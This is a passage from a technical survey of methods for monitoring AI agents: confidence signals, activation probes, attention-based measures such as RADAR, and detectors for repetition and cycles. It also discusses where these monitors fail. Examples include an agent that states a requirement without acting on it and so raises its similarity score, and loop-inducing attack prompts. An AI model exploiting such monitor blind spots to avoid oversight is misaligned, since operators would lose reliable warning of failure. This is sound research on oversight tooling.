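*Last Step Matters* found that early doubt barely predicts failure. It tested five open-weight models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, on 646 questions from three benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks, BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, ask for facts that are hard to find on the web, and the third is Humanity's Last Exam. Each agent could search the web and read pages, had at most 80 tool calls, and attempted every question eight times. The analysis over time compared runs of at least 11 steps at equal fractions of their length.

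Stated confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.85 at the end of a run, but no signal reached 0.70 when the run was 90% complete. Using the lowest confidence so far instead of the current one raised the AUROC at the halfway point only from 0.60 to 0.62, and classifiers that combined five signals did no better than stated confidence alone.

The effect on an actual alarm is large. The recall and precision below are averages over the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The false-alarm rates are rough estimates based on those averages and the average failure rate of 62%.

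| When the monitor checks | Alarm if confidence is below | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 80 | 62% | 68% | 48% |
| Halfway | 90 | 96% | 64% | 88% |
| At the end | 80 | 46% | 95% | 4% |
| At the end | 90 | 76% | 88% | 17% |

A threshold of 90 is usable at the end of a run, but halfway through, it catches nearly every failure only because it flags nearly every run.

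Log-probability statistics were weaker at the end and varied more between models. On the Chinese benchmark, perplexity averaged over a run had an AUROC of 0.724 for GLM-4.7 but 0.273 for DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek's failed runs usually had lower perplexity than its successful ones, so an alarm for high perplexity would have tended to flag the successful runs.

The confidence an agent states at the end isn't always a strong signal either. It scored 0.614 on Humanity's Last Exam in the HTC study, compared with 0.744 to 0.862 here. The two studies used different models and prompts, so operators should test the signal on their own agent before relying on it.

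The paper's explanation for the weak early signal is that agents often abandon a line of search. In a test of this explanation, phrases such as "let me try a different approach" appeared at least once in 86.8% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. The correlation between confidence and correctness stayed below 0.15 before the last change of direction and was between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. The same pattern appeared among easy, medium and hard questions for GLM-4.7, so difficulty alone doesn't account for it. Steps after the last change are also nearer the end of the run, which could explain part of the increase.

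The choice of question doesn't seem to explain the result, because the two prompts about the final answer showed the same weak start and late rise. However, the paper tested those prompts on only one model and two benchmarks.

Coding is a partial exception. On TerminalBench 2.0, an earlier version of the command-line benchmark described above, the AUROC of three models' stated confidence was between 0.66 and 0.78 halfway through a run and between 0.79 and 0.87 at the end. This is probably because commands change files, so an early mistake stays in place, whereas an agent can discard a bad web search without lasting effects. The agents also changed direction less often, in 50% of runs. A mid-run confidence alert may therefore be somewhat informative for an agent like the one in the invented run.

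For the research tasks, the paper also compared two ways of acting on low confidence. One made the agent stop and reconsider whenever confidence fell below 80 during a run. The other let the run finish and, if final confidence was below 90, restarted the task and told the agent that its previous answer was probably wrong. With a similar number of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy for both models on all three benchmarks. Restarting is easy when the agent has only read web pages, but a coding agent would first have to undo its changes.

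### Confidence from internal activations

If an agent's internal state carries more information about its chance of success than its stated confidence does, a probe might detect failures that stated confidence misses. Mammen and colleagues tested this on three small open-weight coding models in three environments (200 Bash tasks, 1,014 database queries and 971 Python problems), with at most ten turns per run. Besides the probe on actions, they built a second method from 28 features that describe how the activations change between steps. One feature is the cosine displacement, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the activation vectors at two successive points. It is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

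In each of the nine combinations of model and environment, one of the two internal methods had the highest AUROC. The action probe scored between 0.650 and 0.842, HTC between 0.575 and 0.800, and the average token probability between 0.454 and 0.702. The better internal method beat HTC by 0.03 to 0.14.

These results concern whole runs. A monitor could update the average activation after every action, but the study doesn't measure how well the probe would predict failure from the first half of a run. It also leaves out stated confidence, the strongest signal at the end of the research tasks. Because each model made only one attempt per task, the study can't separate signs that a run was going badly from signs that the task was hard.

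### Training agents to predict their own failure

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, separates these two explanations and also tries to improve the signal. After each action, the agent, a 7-billion-parameter model, outputs a probability that the whole attempt will succeed. Training rewards it with 1 − (c − Y)², where c is that probability and Y is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails.

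Honest estimates maximise this reward on average. If an attempt has a 20% chance of success, stating 0.9 earns 0.99 on success and 0.19 on failure, for an average of 0.35. Stating 0.2 earns an average of 0.84.

A step's confidence can look predictive because the task is easy, because the attempt is going well, or because the step's position in the run indicates the outcome. Failed attempts tend to run longer, so a late step more often belongs to a failure. In a first experiment on recorded runs, training raised AUROC from 0.517 to 0.681 in ALFWorld (household tasks described in text), from 0.578 to 0.722 in TextWorld (text adventure games), and from 0.462 to 0.850 in WebShop (a simulated online shop). But a predictor that used only the step number and output length scored 0.787, 0.855 and 0.799, beating the trained agent in ALFWorld and TextWorld.

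Hathidara then trained the agent as it acted in ALFWorld, with six attempts at each task. The next table covers only the first three steps, where a step's position provides almost no information. The ranges cover four versions of the reward.

| Comparison | AUROC before training | AUROC after training |
|---|---|---|
| Any successful attempt with any failed one | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |
| Tasks with each other, using mean confidence per task | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 |
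| Successful and failed attempts at the same task | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |

The agent became better at recognising, from its first step, which tasks it would fail. It did not become measurably better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, but that comparison depends on only 15 to 20 tasks with mixed outcomes and could have missed a modest improvement.

After training, the expected calibration error (ECE) over all steps fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, mostly because confidence scores were lower overall. Mean confidence dropped from 0.475 to between 0.082 and 0.163, closer to the 5.7% of steps that belonged to successful attempts. The results for the 10% most confident early steps are a better indication of practical value. These steps belonged to successful attempts 56% to 66% of the time, compared with 49% before training, while 20% of all attempts succeeded.

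Results were more encouraging on TextWorld, where training raised AUROC between attempts at the same task by 0.265 at the first step and by 0.070 over the first three steps. The improvement disappeared over whole attempts.

The training study is therefore only a partial exception to the negative finding from research tasks. Early confidence can predict failure, but in ALFWorld it mainly predicts which tasks are too hard. This helps an operator decide at the outset whether to hand a task to a person, but it is much less useful for detecting when a promising run has gone wrong. The evidence also comes from one small model family in text-based environments. The activation study is not an exception, because it includes no test early in the run. The higher mid-run figures on TerminalBench are the more relevant exception for coding agents, although they too compare runs across tasks of different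 difficulty.

### Comparing uncertainty with the evidence

An agent that finds conflicting sources ought to be uncertain. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Search with Hierarchical Meta-Cognitive Monitoring Inspired by Cognitive Neuroscience*, therefore built a monitor for search agents that compares the agent's uncertainty with that of the documents it retrieves. It works in four stages at each step:

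1. Group the retrieved documents by meaning and compute the search entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of the evidence in each group.
2. Compute the reasoning entropy, which is the average token entropy of the agent's reasoning.
3. Calculate the reasoning entropy to be expected from the evidence: a × search entropy + b. The monitor fits a and b to steps from past successful runs.
4. Flag the step if the actual reasoning entropy differs from the expected value by more than k standard deviations, in either direction. The standard deviation also comes from successful runs, and k is 2.

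For example, suppose that a is 0.4, b is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the monitor flags any gap above 0.2. If four of five equally weighted documents agree, the search entropy is 0.50 and the expected reasoning entropy is also 0.50. An actual value of 0.75 triggers a flag because the agent is unsure despite fairly clear evidence. If all five documents differ, the search entropy is 1.61 and the expected reasoning entropy is 0.94. An actual value of 0.60 triggers a flag because the agent is too sure. An alarm set to trigger whenever reasoning entropy exceeds 0.7 would catch only the first case.

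Flagged steps go to a second language model, which compares them with similar steps from past runs and can suggest a correction. On 100 questions from a version of BrowseComp with a fixed set of documents, this raised one search agent's accuracy from 51% to 62%. Without the search entropy, accuracy was 57%, and without the memory of past runs it was 53%. Two weaker agents improved from 21% to 26% and from 5% to 29%. The comparison with the evidence therefore seems to help, but for the first agent it added just five correct answers out of 100.

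The monitor added 3% to 7% to the running time, while a language model that reviewed every step added 12% to 22%. Accuracy was highest when k was about 2. Lower values triggered too many reviews, and higher values delayed reviews that the agent needed.

Sun and colleagues judged the system by task accuracy, which doesn't show how many flags were correct. The limit also applies to each step, so longer runs are more likely to contain a false flag. If the gaps in successful runs followed a normal distribution, a k of 2 would flag about 5% of their steps, and about 60% of successful runs with 20 independent steps would contain at least one flag. That rate is acceptable when a flag only starts an automatic review that may find nothing wrong, but not when it stops the run or calls a person.

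The method would not have helped in the invented run, even if it had used test results instead of documents. From step 6 on, the agent's only evidence was a passing test, so high confidence matched the evidence.

### Patterns over several steps

The meaning of a drop in confidence also depends on what the agent is doing. Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, plans to label every step with an action type, such as retrieving information or running code, and to search the labelled sequences for patterns that separate successful runs from failed ones. The patterns are formulas in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how values change over time. Its operators include "always" and "eventually", so a formula could require confidence to stay above 0.5 whenever the agent moves from retrieving information to writing up its results.

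The proposal also carries less of the earlier confidence forward when a tool call returns an unexpected result. Before each call, the monitor uses the model's token probabilities to estimate the probability the model assigns to success, an error and an empty result. After the call, it multiplies the earlier confidence by exp(−cross-entropy), which for a single observed result equals the probability the model assigned to that result. If the agent in the invented run had assigned a 20% probability to a failing test, the monitor would multiply the confidence it carries forward from step 4 by 0.2.

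A rule that accounts for action type could ignore the drop at step 4, since low confidence is normal just after a failing test, but give a warning if confidence stayed low through later edits. Mao plans to test whether such rules can give warnings before a run ends, and whether labelling the actions improves on using confidence alone. The supporting results so far come from multi-step reasoning problems, not from agents that use tools.

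## Measuring where an agent's attention goes

In the invented run, the agent never acts on its second requirement, to break nothing else. Anyone with access to the model's internals can look for this kind of neglect by measuring attention focus, the share of the model's attention weights that falls on chosen parts of its input. An alert that fires when focus on the requirement drops too low could miss failures, because some failed answers show more attention to the instructions than successful ones. Researchers also dispute whether attention weights explain a model's output at all.

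### How attention weights work

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that hold a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and update it layer by layer. Attention is the part of each layer that moves information between tokens. For the token the model is currently processing, it works as follows:

1. The model computes a query vector from the current token, and a key vector and a value vector from every token so far.
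2. It scores each token by taking the dot product of the query and that token's key, then dividing by the square root of the key's length.
3. It converts the scores into weights with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The weights are positive and add up to 1.
4. It multiplies each token's value vector by its weight and adds up the results.

If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, raising e to these powers gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

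Each layer computes attention several times in parallel, in units called heads, and each head produces its own set of attention weights. The small open-weight model LLaMA-3.2-3B has 24 heads in each of its 28 layers, so it produces 672 sets of weights for every token it writes. With a context of 10,000 tokens, a monitor has to reduce about 6.7 million weights to a single number for each new token.

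### Choosing layers, heads and text

The result depends on which layers the monitor includes. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) measured the entropy of attention in several small models. In OPT-1.3B, it fell from 3.91 in the first layer, equivalent to spreading attention evenly over about 50 tokens, to 0.79 in the 23rd, equivalent to about 2 tokens. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, attention was narrow in layer 3, broad in layer 8 and narrow again in layer 14. An average over all layers can therefore differ a lot from an average over the last few.

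Language models direct a large share of attention to the first few tokens whatever those tokens contain, an effect known as the attention sink. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, average attention normally fell by 90% between a distance of 5 tokens and a distance of 80. At a distance of 100, where the measurement included the first token of the text, it jumped to 3.7 times its value at 5. An agent's instructions usually come first in its context, so measured attention to them can reflect their position rather than their content.

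Focus also falls as a run gets longer. A 200-token bug report makes up 10% of a 2,000-token context but only 2% of a 10,000-token context. A model that attended equally to every token would therefore show an 80% drop in focus, and a fixed lower limit would trigger an alert in any sufficiently long run. Dividing the text's share of attention by its share of the context removes this effect.

### The constraint attention score

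Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, built a correction for length into their constraint attention score. It measures attention to a constraint, meaning an instruction about how to do a task. For each token the model writes, the calculation has four steps:

1. For one head, find the smallest set of tokens that together hold at least half of the attention.
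2. Compute the fraction of tokens in this set that belong to the constraint.
3. Divide by the constraint's share of all tokens in the context.
4. Average the result over all heads in the last four layers.

A score of 1 means constraint tokens are as common in the high-attention set as in the whole context. In the example below, the context has ten tokens and the constraint is "break nothing else".

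| Token | Attention weight |
|---|---|
| Fix | 0.22 |
| the | 0.02 |
| bug | 0.16 |
| break | 0.06 |
| nothing | 0.18 |
| else | 0.03 |
| edit | 0.12 |
| test | 0.08 |
| failed | 0.09 |
| again | 0.04 |

The two largest weights add up to 0.40, and the third brings the total to 0.56, so the set consists of "Fix", "nothing" and "bug". One of these three tokens belongs to the constraint, which makes up three of the ten tokens in the context. The score for this head is (1/3) ÷ (3/10) = 1.11. If the only other head scored 0, the average would be 0.56.

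The score counts tokens without regard to their attention weights. The constraint's three tokens receive 27% of the attention, slightly less than their 30% share of the context. A measure based on weights would therefore give 0.27 ÷ 0.30 = 0.90, which is below 1, whereas the score is above 1.

### More attention in failed answers

Qi and colleagues studied why extra instructions make models fail at tasks they can otherwise do. They took tasks that a model had solved, turned features of its answers into constraints, such as a minimum number of sentences, and gave it the tasks again with these constraints added. On average across mathematics, question answering and coding, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 91.4% of the tasks, while GLM-Z1-32B solved 64.9%. In one coding task, a constraint required the word "close" in a function or variable name. Gemini 2.5 Flash added it to the function name that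 the task had specified, although it could have put it in a variable name instead.

Qi and colleagues compared constraint attention scores in successful and failed answers from seven models on the mathematics tasks. Failed answers had higher scores at most points in the answer, and the gap widened towards the end. An alert for low attention to the constraints would probably have flagged successful answers more often than failed ones.

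This doesn't justify simply reversing the alert. The constraints in this experiment were added to a task, whereas "break nothing else" is part of the agent's task in the invented run. A model already in difficulty may also return to its instructions more often, which would make the extra attention a result of the failure. The comparison uses average scores for single answers, so it doesn't show how well a threshold would separate individual agent runs. An operator would need past runs to establish whether low or high attention goes with failure, separately for the task and for each constraint.

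### RADAR

A monitor can also follow how attention changes over time. RADAR, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) present in *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, uses such changes to detect reasoning that continues without making progress. It assigns each reasoning trace to one of four states:

| State | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| Direct answering | Reaches an answer without reconsidering earlier conclusions |
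| Effective reflection | Reconsiders one to five times, makes progress and reaches an answer |
| Excessive reflection | Reconsiders more than five times and adds little after a complete solution |
| Persistent looping | Repeats the same wording until it reaches the token limit |

These states do not depend on whether the answer is correct. A short, wrong answer counts as direct answering, so RADAR would not raise an alert for it.

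The first of its two attention measures is the prompt attention share, which is how much of the current token's attention falls on the prompt, averaged over layers. However, the paper's formula adds up attention on the generated text, and the paper interprets high values both ways in its discussion. This has little effect on RADAR's classifier, because the two shares add up to almost exactly 1 and training can reverse the sign. But it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to write an alert for a falling prompt share, because the published curves don't reliably show which direction is bad.

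The second measure, cross-context token similarity, compares each word's share of the attention on the prompt with its share of the attention on the output. Suppose both texts contain only the words "bug" and "test". "Bug" gets 60% of the attention on the prompt and 20% on the output, while "test" gets 40% and 80%. Each word's share differs by 0.4, so the similarity is 1 − (0.4 + 0.4) ÷ 2 = 0.6.

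In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, this similarity averaged 0.81 for direct answering and 0.71 for effective reflection, but only 0.12 for excessive reflection and 0.39 for looping. A single threshold would separate the first two from the last two well. In GLM-4.7-Flash, however, looping traces averaged 0.75, close to the 0.81 for effective reflection, so the same threshold would probably miss most loops.

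RADAR's classifier estimates which state the trace will end up in by combining the trend in prompt attention share, the level of similarity so far and the logarithm of the number of tokens written.

### RADAR's accuracy

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested RADAR on five open-weight reasoning models with roughly 8 to 32 billion parameters. Five of the nine datasets contained ordinary questions, from school arithmetic to graduate science, and the other four each contained a different kind of prompt designed to cause runaway reasoning. RADAR identified the correct state for 89.8% of traces on average, and for between 84.3% and 93.8% on individual models. On econometrics questions, it was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

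Part of this accuracy may come from recognising the type of prompt. The training examples of excessive reflection came from one attack, Recur, while those of direct answering came from school arithmetic. When Recur failed to cause any loops in GLM-4.7-Flash, RADAR still labelled every trace as excessive reflection. The paper argues that the model really was reflecting too much and prints a supporting trace, but a classifier that recognised Recur prompts would give the same result. However, RADAR also identified all successful attacks that used questions with a missing premise, a type of prompt absent from its training sources.

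For an alert, it matters more to distinguish the two harmless states from the two harmful ones. The table shows how accurately three thresholds on the combined probability of the harmful states do this, and the average position at which successful attacks crossed each threshold.

| Threshold | Accuracy at the last check | Recur | LoopLLM | Missing premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85.1% | Token 75 | Token 997 | Token 450 |
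| 0.7 | 87.4% | Token 267 | Token 1,269 | Token 735 |
| 0.9 | 88.4% | Token 1,911 | Token 2,461 | Token 1,599 |
| Start of repetition | – | Token 994 | Token 2,141 | Token 4,447 |

A threshold of 0.5 gives a warning well before the repetition starts, while a warning at 0.9 comes too late for two of the three attacks. But the accuracy figures are for the last check on each trace, and the token positions cover only attacks that worked, so neither shows how many harmless traces an early alert would interrupt.

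Output length could also explain some of the performance, since it is one of the classifier's three inputs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues point out that attacks crossed the 0.5 threshold before reaching the average length of a normal answer, which was at least 1,184 tokens for every model, so RADAR probably doesn't rely on length alone. A comparison with a classifier that uses only length would be more convincing, given how well step number and output length alone did in Hathidara's first experiment.

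### Correcting the attention

When RADAR predicts a harmful state, it can also edit the model's attention weights. It moves the balance of attention between prompt and output towards the level in normal traces, and reduces attention to words that get a larger share of attention within the output than within the prompt. Across the five models, the proportion of attacks that ended in a loop fell from 37.0% to 27.2%. The reduction was 16 percentage points in two models but 2.4 in Qwen3.6-27B.

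Accuracy on ordinary questions rose from 67.5% to 71.5% on average, and by 10.4 points for Qwen3.6-27B. The correction should stay inactive on these questions, so there is no obvious reason for such a large gain, and the result needs replication.

Forbidding the model from writing any sequence of three tokens twice is a much simpler method than RADAR, and it stopped more loops. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, it reduced the loop rate from 56% to 0%, while RADAR reduced it to 40%. However, the simpler method lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 8 points, while RADAR lowered it by 0.8 points.

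The experiment gives some evidence that attention helps to sustain loops, since changing it made them less common. A comparison with random edits of the same size would show whether these particular corrections matter or whether any disturbance can break a loop. RADAR's tests also cover repetition within a single reasoning trace. An agent can write new reasoning at every step and still repeat its actions, which a monitor can detect from the tool calls.

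### Attention between prompt, reasoning and answer

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) measures attention between a model's prompt, reasoning and final answer. For attention from the answer to the prompt, it sums the weights that each answer token gives to all prompt tokens, then averages over answer tokens, heads and layers. It excludes the first token of the text, because it acts as an attention sink, and the formatting tokens that mark the parts of a conversation.

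The study compared these measures with monitorability across versions of two small models saved at different points in reinforcement learning. Monitorability is how well another language model can tell from the reasoning whether a misleading hint influenced the answer. More monitorable versions tended to attend more to the prompt, both while reasoning and while answering. Surprisingly, they tended to attend less to their reasoning while writing the answer.

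This would suggest that the more monitorable versions base their answers less on their stated reasoning, if attention showed what a model relies on. Xiong and colleagues warn that changes in attention do not necessarily mean the model integrates the information it attends to. They also note that the monitorability test changes the prompt, so models that depend heavily on the prompt may do well on it for that reason alone.

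The study compares versions of a model rather than individual runs, so it provides no evidence that a drop in attention to the prompt predicts failure. It is still useful for building a monitor because it shows that the three flows can move in opposite directions, which a single focus score would hide.

### Whether attention explains the output

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) makes the main case against reading attention as an explanation. It argues that if attention explains a prediction, words that receive a lot of attention should also be important by other measures, and moving attention to other words should change the prediction. Jain and Wallace tested both ideas mainly on BiLSTMs, an older type of network that reads text in both directions, with a single attention layer on top.

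The first test compared attention with two measures of a word's importance: how sensitive the output is to small changes in the word's input (its gradient), and how much the output changes when the word is removed. On film reviews, attention's rank correlation was about 0.37 with the gradient measure and 0.30 with word removal, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. In a simpler network that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients was about 0.65.

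For the second test, they searched for very different attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged, and often found them. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste", but weights that highlighted "was" gave the same prediction, a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. This can happen because a word's vector already contains information from the surrounding words when the attention weights are applied.

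Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but disputed their second test, which changed the attention weights separately for each text without showing that a trained model would ever produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide one valid explanation even if others exist. On some of the datasets, giving every word equal weight worked almost as well as learned attention, so those datasets could not show much about what the learned weights mean.

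They then tested whether attention weights contain useful information outside the model that produced them. They gave the weights to a simpler model that sees each word in isolation and measured its F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The table shows results for two of the tasks.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes records | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for every word | 0.404 | 0.863 |
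| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.888 |
| Attention of the original model | 0.753 | 0.905 |
| Alternative attention with similar predictions | 0.503 | 0.700 |

The original attention weights were the most useful, and the alternative weights did much worse. On a third task, about anaemia, the alternative weights did as well as the originals (0.932 and 0.931). Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that attention weights are often informative, but not that they identify the cause of a particular output.

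*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) takes a third position, arguing that anyone who wants to know which words mattered should use input saliency methods, such as gradients, which are designed for that purpose. But when *ICE* (2026) tested attention and gradient rankings in newer language models by deleting words, the rankings did worse than chance in 18 of 56 English settings. Most of these failures involved gradients, which often gave the highest importance to function words at the start of a sentence.

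More recent evidence from transformers is also mixed. RADAR's edits changed behaviour, but Dangal and Shakya's had no clear benefit. They increased the attention scores of function words and punctuation, which they expected to help models retain context. Attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24%, but predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B and may have worsened in LLaMA-3.2-3B. In OPT-1.3B, small gains at short distances offset small losses at longer ones. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase in attention only for tokens five positions back, so the lack of an effect at longer distances is less certain.

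Dangal and Shakya also claim that the rate at which attention fades with distance doesn't predict how well a model retrieves facts, but their own figures fit the opposite view. At 80 tokens, attention had faded least in OPT-1.3B, which ranked the right name first in 84.0% of trials, and most in GPT-2, which did so in 10.0%. LLaMA-3.2-1B was in between on both measures. This isn't strong evidence for either view, because there were only three models and they also differed in size.

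Attention can serve as a monitoring signal while this dispute is unresolved, but the dispute matters when someone has to act on an alert. Low attention to "break nothing else" would not prove that the agent had ignored the requirement, and increasing that attention would not necessarily make it run the missing tests.

### Substitutes for closed models

Customers of closed models cannot measure attention, but as a substitute they can compare the text of each step with the task statement. An embedding model converts both texts into vectors, which point in similar directions when the texts have similar meanings, and the monitor computes the cosine of the angle between them. A low cosine suggests that the agent has moved to another subject.

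Cosine similarity based on shared words is easy to calculate by hand. Suppose the main words of the task are "fix", "bug", "break" and "nothing", and a step contains "fix", "bug" and "parser". Two words match, so the cosine is 2 ÷ √(4 × 3) = 0.58. A step that contains only "run" and "test" scores 0, although testing is part of fixing a bug. An embedding model would capture the relation between tests and bugs, but it would still measure only the subject of a step.

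This is a serious weakness for the invented run, because every step concerns the bug and similarity to the whole task would probably stay high until the end. Comparing each step with each requirement separately might show that no step deals with the second requirement. But an agent could write "I must break nothing else" and never run another test, and its similarity score would still rise. So the measure's accuracy depends on how often failing agents change the subject. When a hosted model returns only a summary of its reasoning, the comparison has to use that summary or the tool calls.

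Another substitute measures influence directly by removing part of the input and checking whether the output changes. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) uses this idea to test methods that identify which input sentences led to an output sentence. One test gives the model only the selected sentences, and a second model judges whether the new output still supports the original sentence. On a dataset of biographies, randomly selected sentences received a negative faithfulness score. The tests are limited because models can write plausible text from memory without the relevant input. Since the results come from biographies, they don't show how accurately the approach would predict an agent's failures.

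A monitor could remove "break nothing else" from the agent's context before a step and ask the model for its next action again. If the action stays the same, the requirement may have had no influence on it. That would be a useful warning at step 8 of the invented run, but not at step 2, where the agent needs to open the file in either case. The action might also stay the same because the agent avoids breaking things even without the instruction. Checking both requirements at all eight steps would take 16 extra model calls, and more if the model's answers vary and the monitor has to repeat each check.

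## Measuring effort, repetition and departure from normal runs

The operator's software can monitor an agent without access to the model's internals or reasoning text by counting steps and tokens, detecting repeated actions, and comparing the run with past successful ones. These signals require almost no computation, but many of them grow as a run gets longer. Failed runs are often longer than successful ones, so such a signal can seem to predict failure when finished runs are analysed, yet be no better than a simple step limit.

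### Run length as the baseline

*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) compared three coding agents on two versions of SWE-bench. Failed runs were longer on average in every case, by between 12.6% and 82.5%. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested whether length alone could be used to detect failure in 660 runs in which an agent served simulated airline and retail customers. The number of steps detected failure with an AUROC of 0.716, compared with 0.670 for a detector designed to find cycles.

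Failed runs are longer on some tasks and shorter on others. In the same study, transcript length had an AUROC of 0.740 on airline tasks but 0.456 on retail tasks, where failed runs were slightly shorter. *CatchBench* (2026) also found that failed runs were shorter on SWE-Gym, a collection of coding tasks. Measured effort also depends on whether commands or their parts are counted. In *DeployBench* (2026), which has agents install research software, Grok-4.20 issued only 10.4 commands per task, but those commands chained together 115.3 separate parts.

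A run's final length is also unknown while it is in progress. Suppose an agent's successful runs take 10 to 30 steps and its failed runs take 20 to 60. At step 15, every run still in progress has the same step count, so the count can't be used to rank them by risk of failure. After step 30, only failed runs remain, so an alarm would always be correct. A step limit works this way, and most agent frameworks already have one. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) lists limits on turns, time, retries and budgets, and *The Cognitive Companion* (Khan and Khan, 2026) gives LangGraph's default as 25 steps. A monitor is worth adding only if it catches more failures than a step limit with the same false-alarm rate, or catches them earlier.

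Many studies of early prediction obscure this problem by testing at a fixed fraction of each run. A quarter of a 100-step run is 25 steps and a quarter of a 40-step run is 10, so the number of steps seen reveals the final length. In *CatchBench*, a model that used only the size of the first quarter had an AUROC of 0.794 on SWE-Gym. Richer features added 0.005, with a 95% interval that included zero. A live monitor could not reproduce the 0.794 because it can't tell when a run is a quarter complete.

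### Length and task difficulty

Agents take longer and fail more often on hard tasks, which could explain much of the link between run length and failure. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) examined 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the same 500 tasks. Failed runs were longer than successful runs by the same agent, but shorter than successful runs by other agents on the same task. Comparing agents on the same task holds difficulty constant but mixes stronger and weaker agents, and stronger agents may take more steps because they investigate and test more.

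Runs of similar length can have very different outcomes. In one task from their data, two agents took 37 and 36 actions on the same one-line fix. The first made a single edit and solved the task, while the second edited the code repeatedly, produced 28 syntax errors and failed.

A fairer test compares repeated attempts by one agent at one task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* gives an example in which an agent attempts two tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses only each task's failure rate as the risk score has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs. Of the 100 pairs of a failed and a successful run, it ranks 81 correctly, ties on 18 and gets one wrong. Within either task, its AUROC is 0.50.

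The study found the same pattern in large collections of runs. More than 99.93% of the pairs of runs compared in a typical AUROC came from different tasks or models, and a predictor based only on task difficulty reached 0.945. When the study compared attempts by the same model at the same task, monitors reached only 0.50 to 0.55 early in a run. They improved later in the run and did better on weaker agents. In simulations with a fixed token budget, stopping runs early helped only when the same-model, same-task AUROC reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93.

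### Repeated actions and cycles

Repetition seems a more direct sign of trouble than length. *DeLoop* (2026) counts a step as a repeat only if the agent makes an earlier tool call again with the same arguments and gets the same result. In its example, an agent had to count clusters of online servers. It searched for an unvisited server three times without marking the one it had found, so the second and third searches returned the same coordinates as the first.

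*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a looser check that ignores the results of tool calls. The software computes a fingerprint of each call's tool name and arguments, keeps the last 20 fingerprints, and detects a stuck loop within three repetitions. It can then ask the user whether to allow the call or break the loop. The developers added this check because their step limits reacted too late. However, the software could also interrupt an agent that repeatedly checks whether a slow job has finished.

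An agent can also repeat a cycle of actions without making the same call twice in a row. *CANDID* (2026), a system for agents that operate a computer through its screen, checks whether the most recent actions repeat a pattern of two to four actions. It counts clicks as the same if they are in nearly the same place, and compares most other actions only by type.

The invented run gives different results under these definitions:

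| Measure | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Same call and same result | 0 | The test failed at step 4 and passed at step 6 |
| Same call, any result | 1 | Step 6 repeats the command from step 4 |
| Returns to an earlier type of action | 2 | Steps 5 and 6 |
| Repeating pattern | Edit, test | Steps 3 to 6 |

A detector that looks for repeated action types could fire at step 6, just as the repair succeeds. The strict definition avoids this mistake. It would also catch the wasted effort in the earlier variation, where the agent reruns the passing test five times, because each rerun is the same call with the same result.

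Counting repeats can also miss agents that give up early, because they may never repeat anything. Most of the failures that Naagarajan and Streif studied were of this kind. Repetition can be productive, too. *Automata from Agent Traces* found that successful runs on the web tasks of WebArena averaged 9.9 loops and failed runs 6.4, so an alarm for many loops would have tended to flag successful runs. For the coding agent SWE-agent, however, failed runs contained more than twice as many loops as successful ones.

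### Learning a state machine from past runs

*Automata from Agent Traces* turns past runs into a finite-state machine, a map of the states an agent can be in and the moves between them. It works as follows:

1. Convert every message in every run into an activity, such as "search", "edit" or "execute".
2. Create one state for each activity, plus a starting state. An agent that has just edited is in the "edit" state, whatever it did before.
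3. Count how often each activity follows each state.
4. Remove moves that occurred only once, unless they are the only way out of a state.

The machine built from 2,000 SWE-agent runs has 25 states. Building it took about a tenth of a second, and replaying a run takes well under a millisecond.

The counts also show how unusual each move is. The estimated probability of a move is (its count + 1) ÷ (all moves from that state + number of activities). Suppose there are six activities and, in past runs, a test was followed by an edit 60 times, another test 10 times and a final answer 24 times. The probability of an edit after a test is then 61 ÷ 100 = 0.61, while a move never seen before has probability 0.01. The surprise of a move is −log₂ of its probability, which is 0.7 bits for the edit and 6.6 bits for the new move. The paper uses averages and extremes of this surprise, together with features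 such as the error rate in each state, to train a classifier that predicts failure. The classifier's AUROC was 0.799 on SWE-agent and up to 0.941 on other data, measured over complete runs of many different tasks.

The live monitor is simpler. After a short warm-up, it raises an alarm when the cycle rate exceeds a threshold learned from past runs. It also has rules for agents that visit too few states or stay in one. The paper presents a cycle-rate threshold of 0.957 as suitable for automatic intervention and one of 0.750 for alerting a person.

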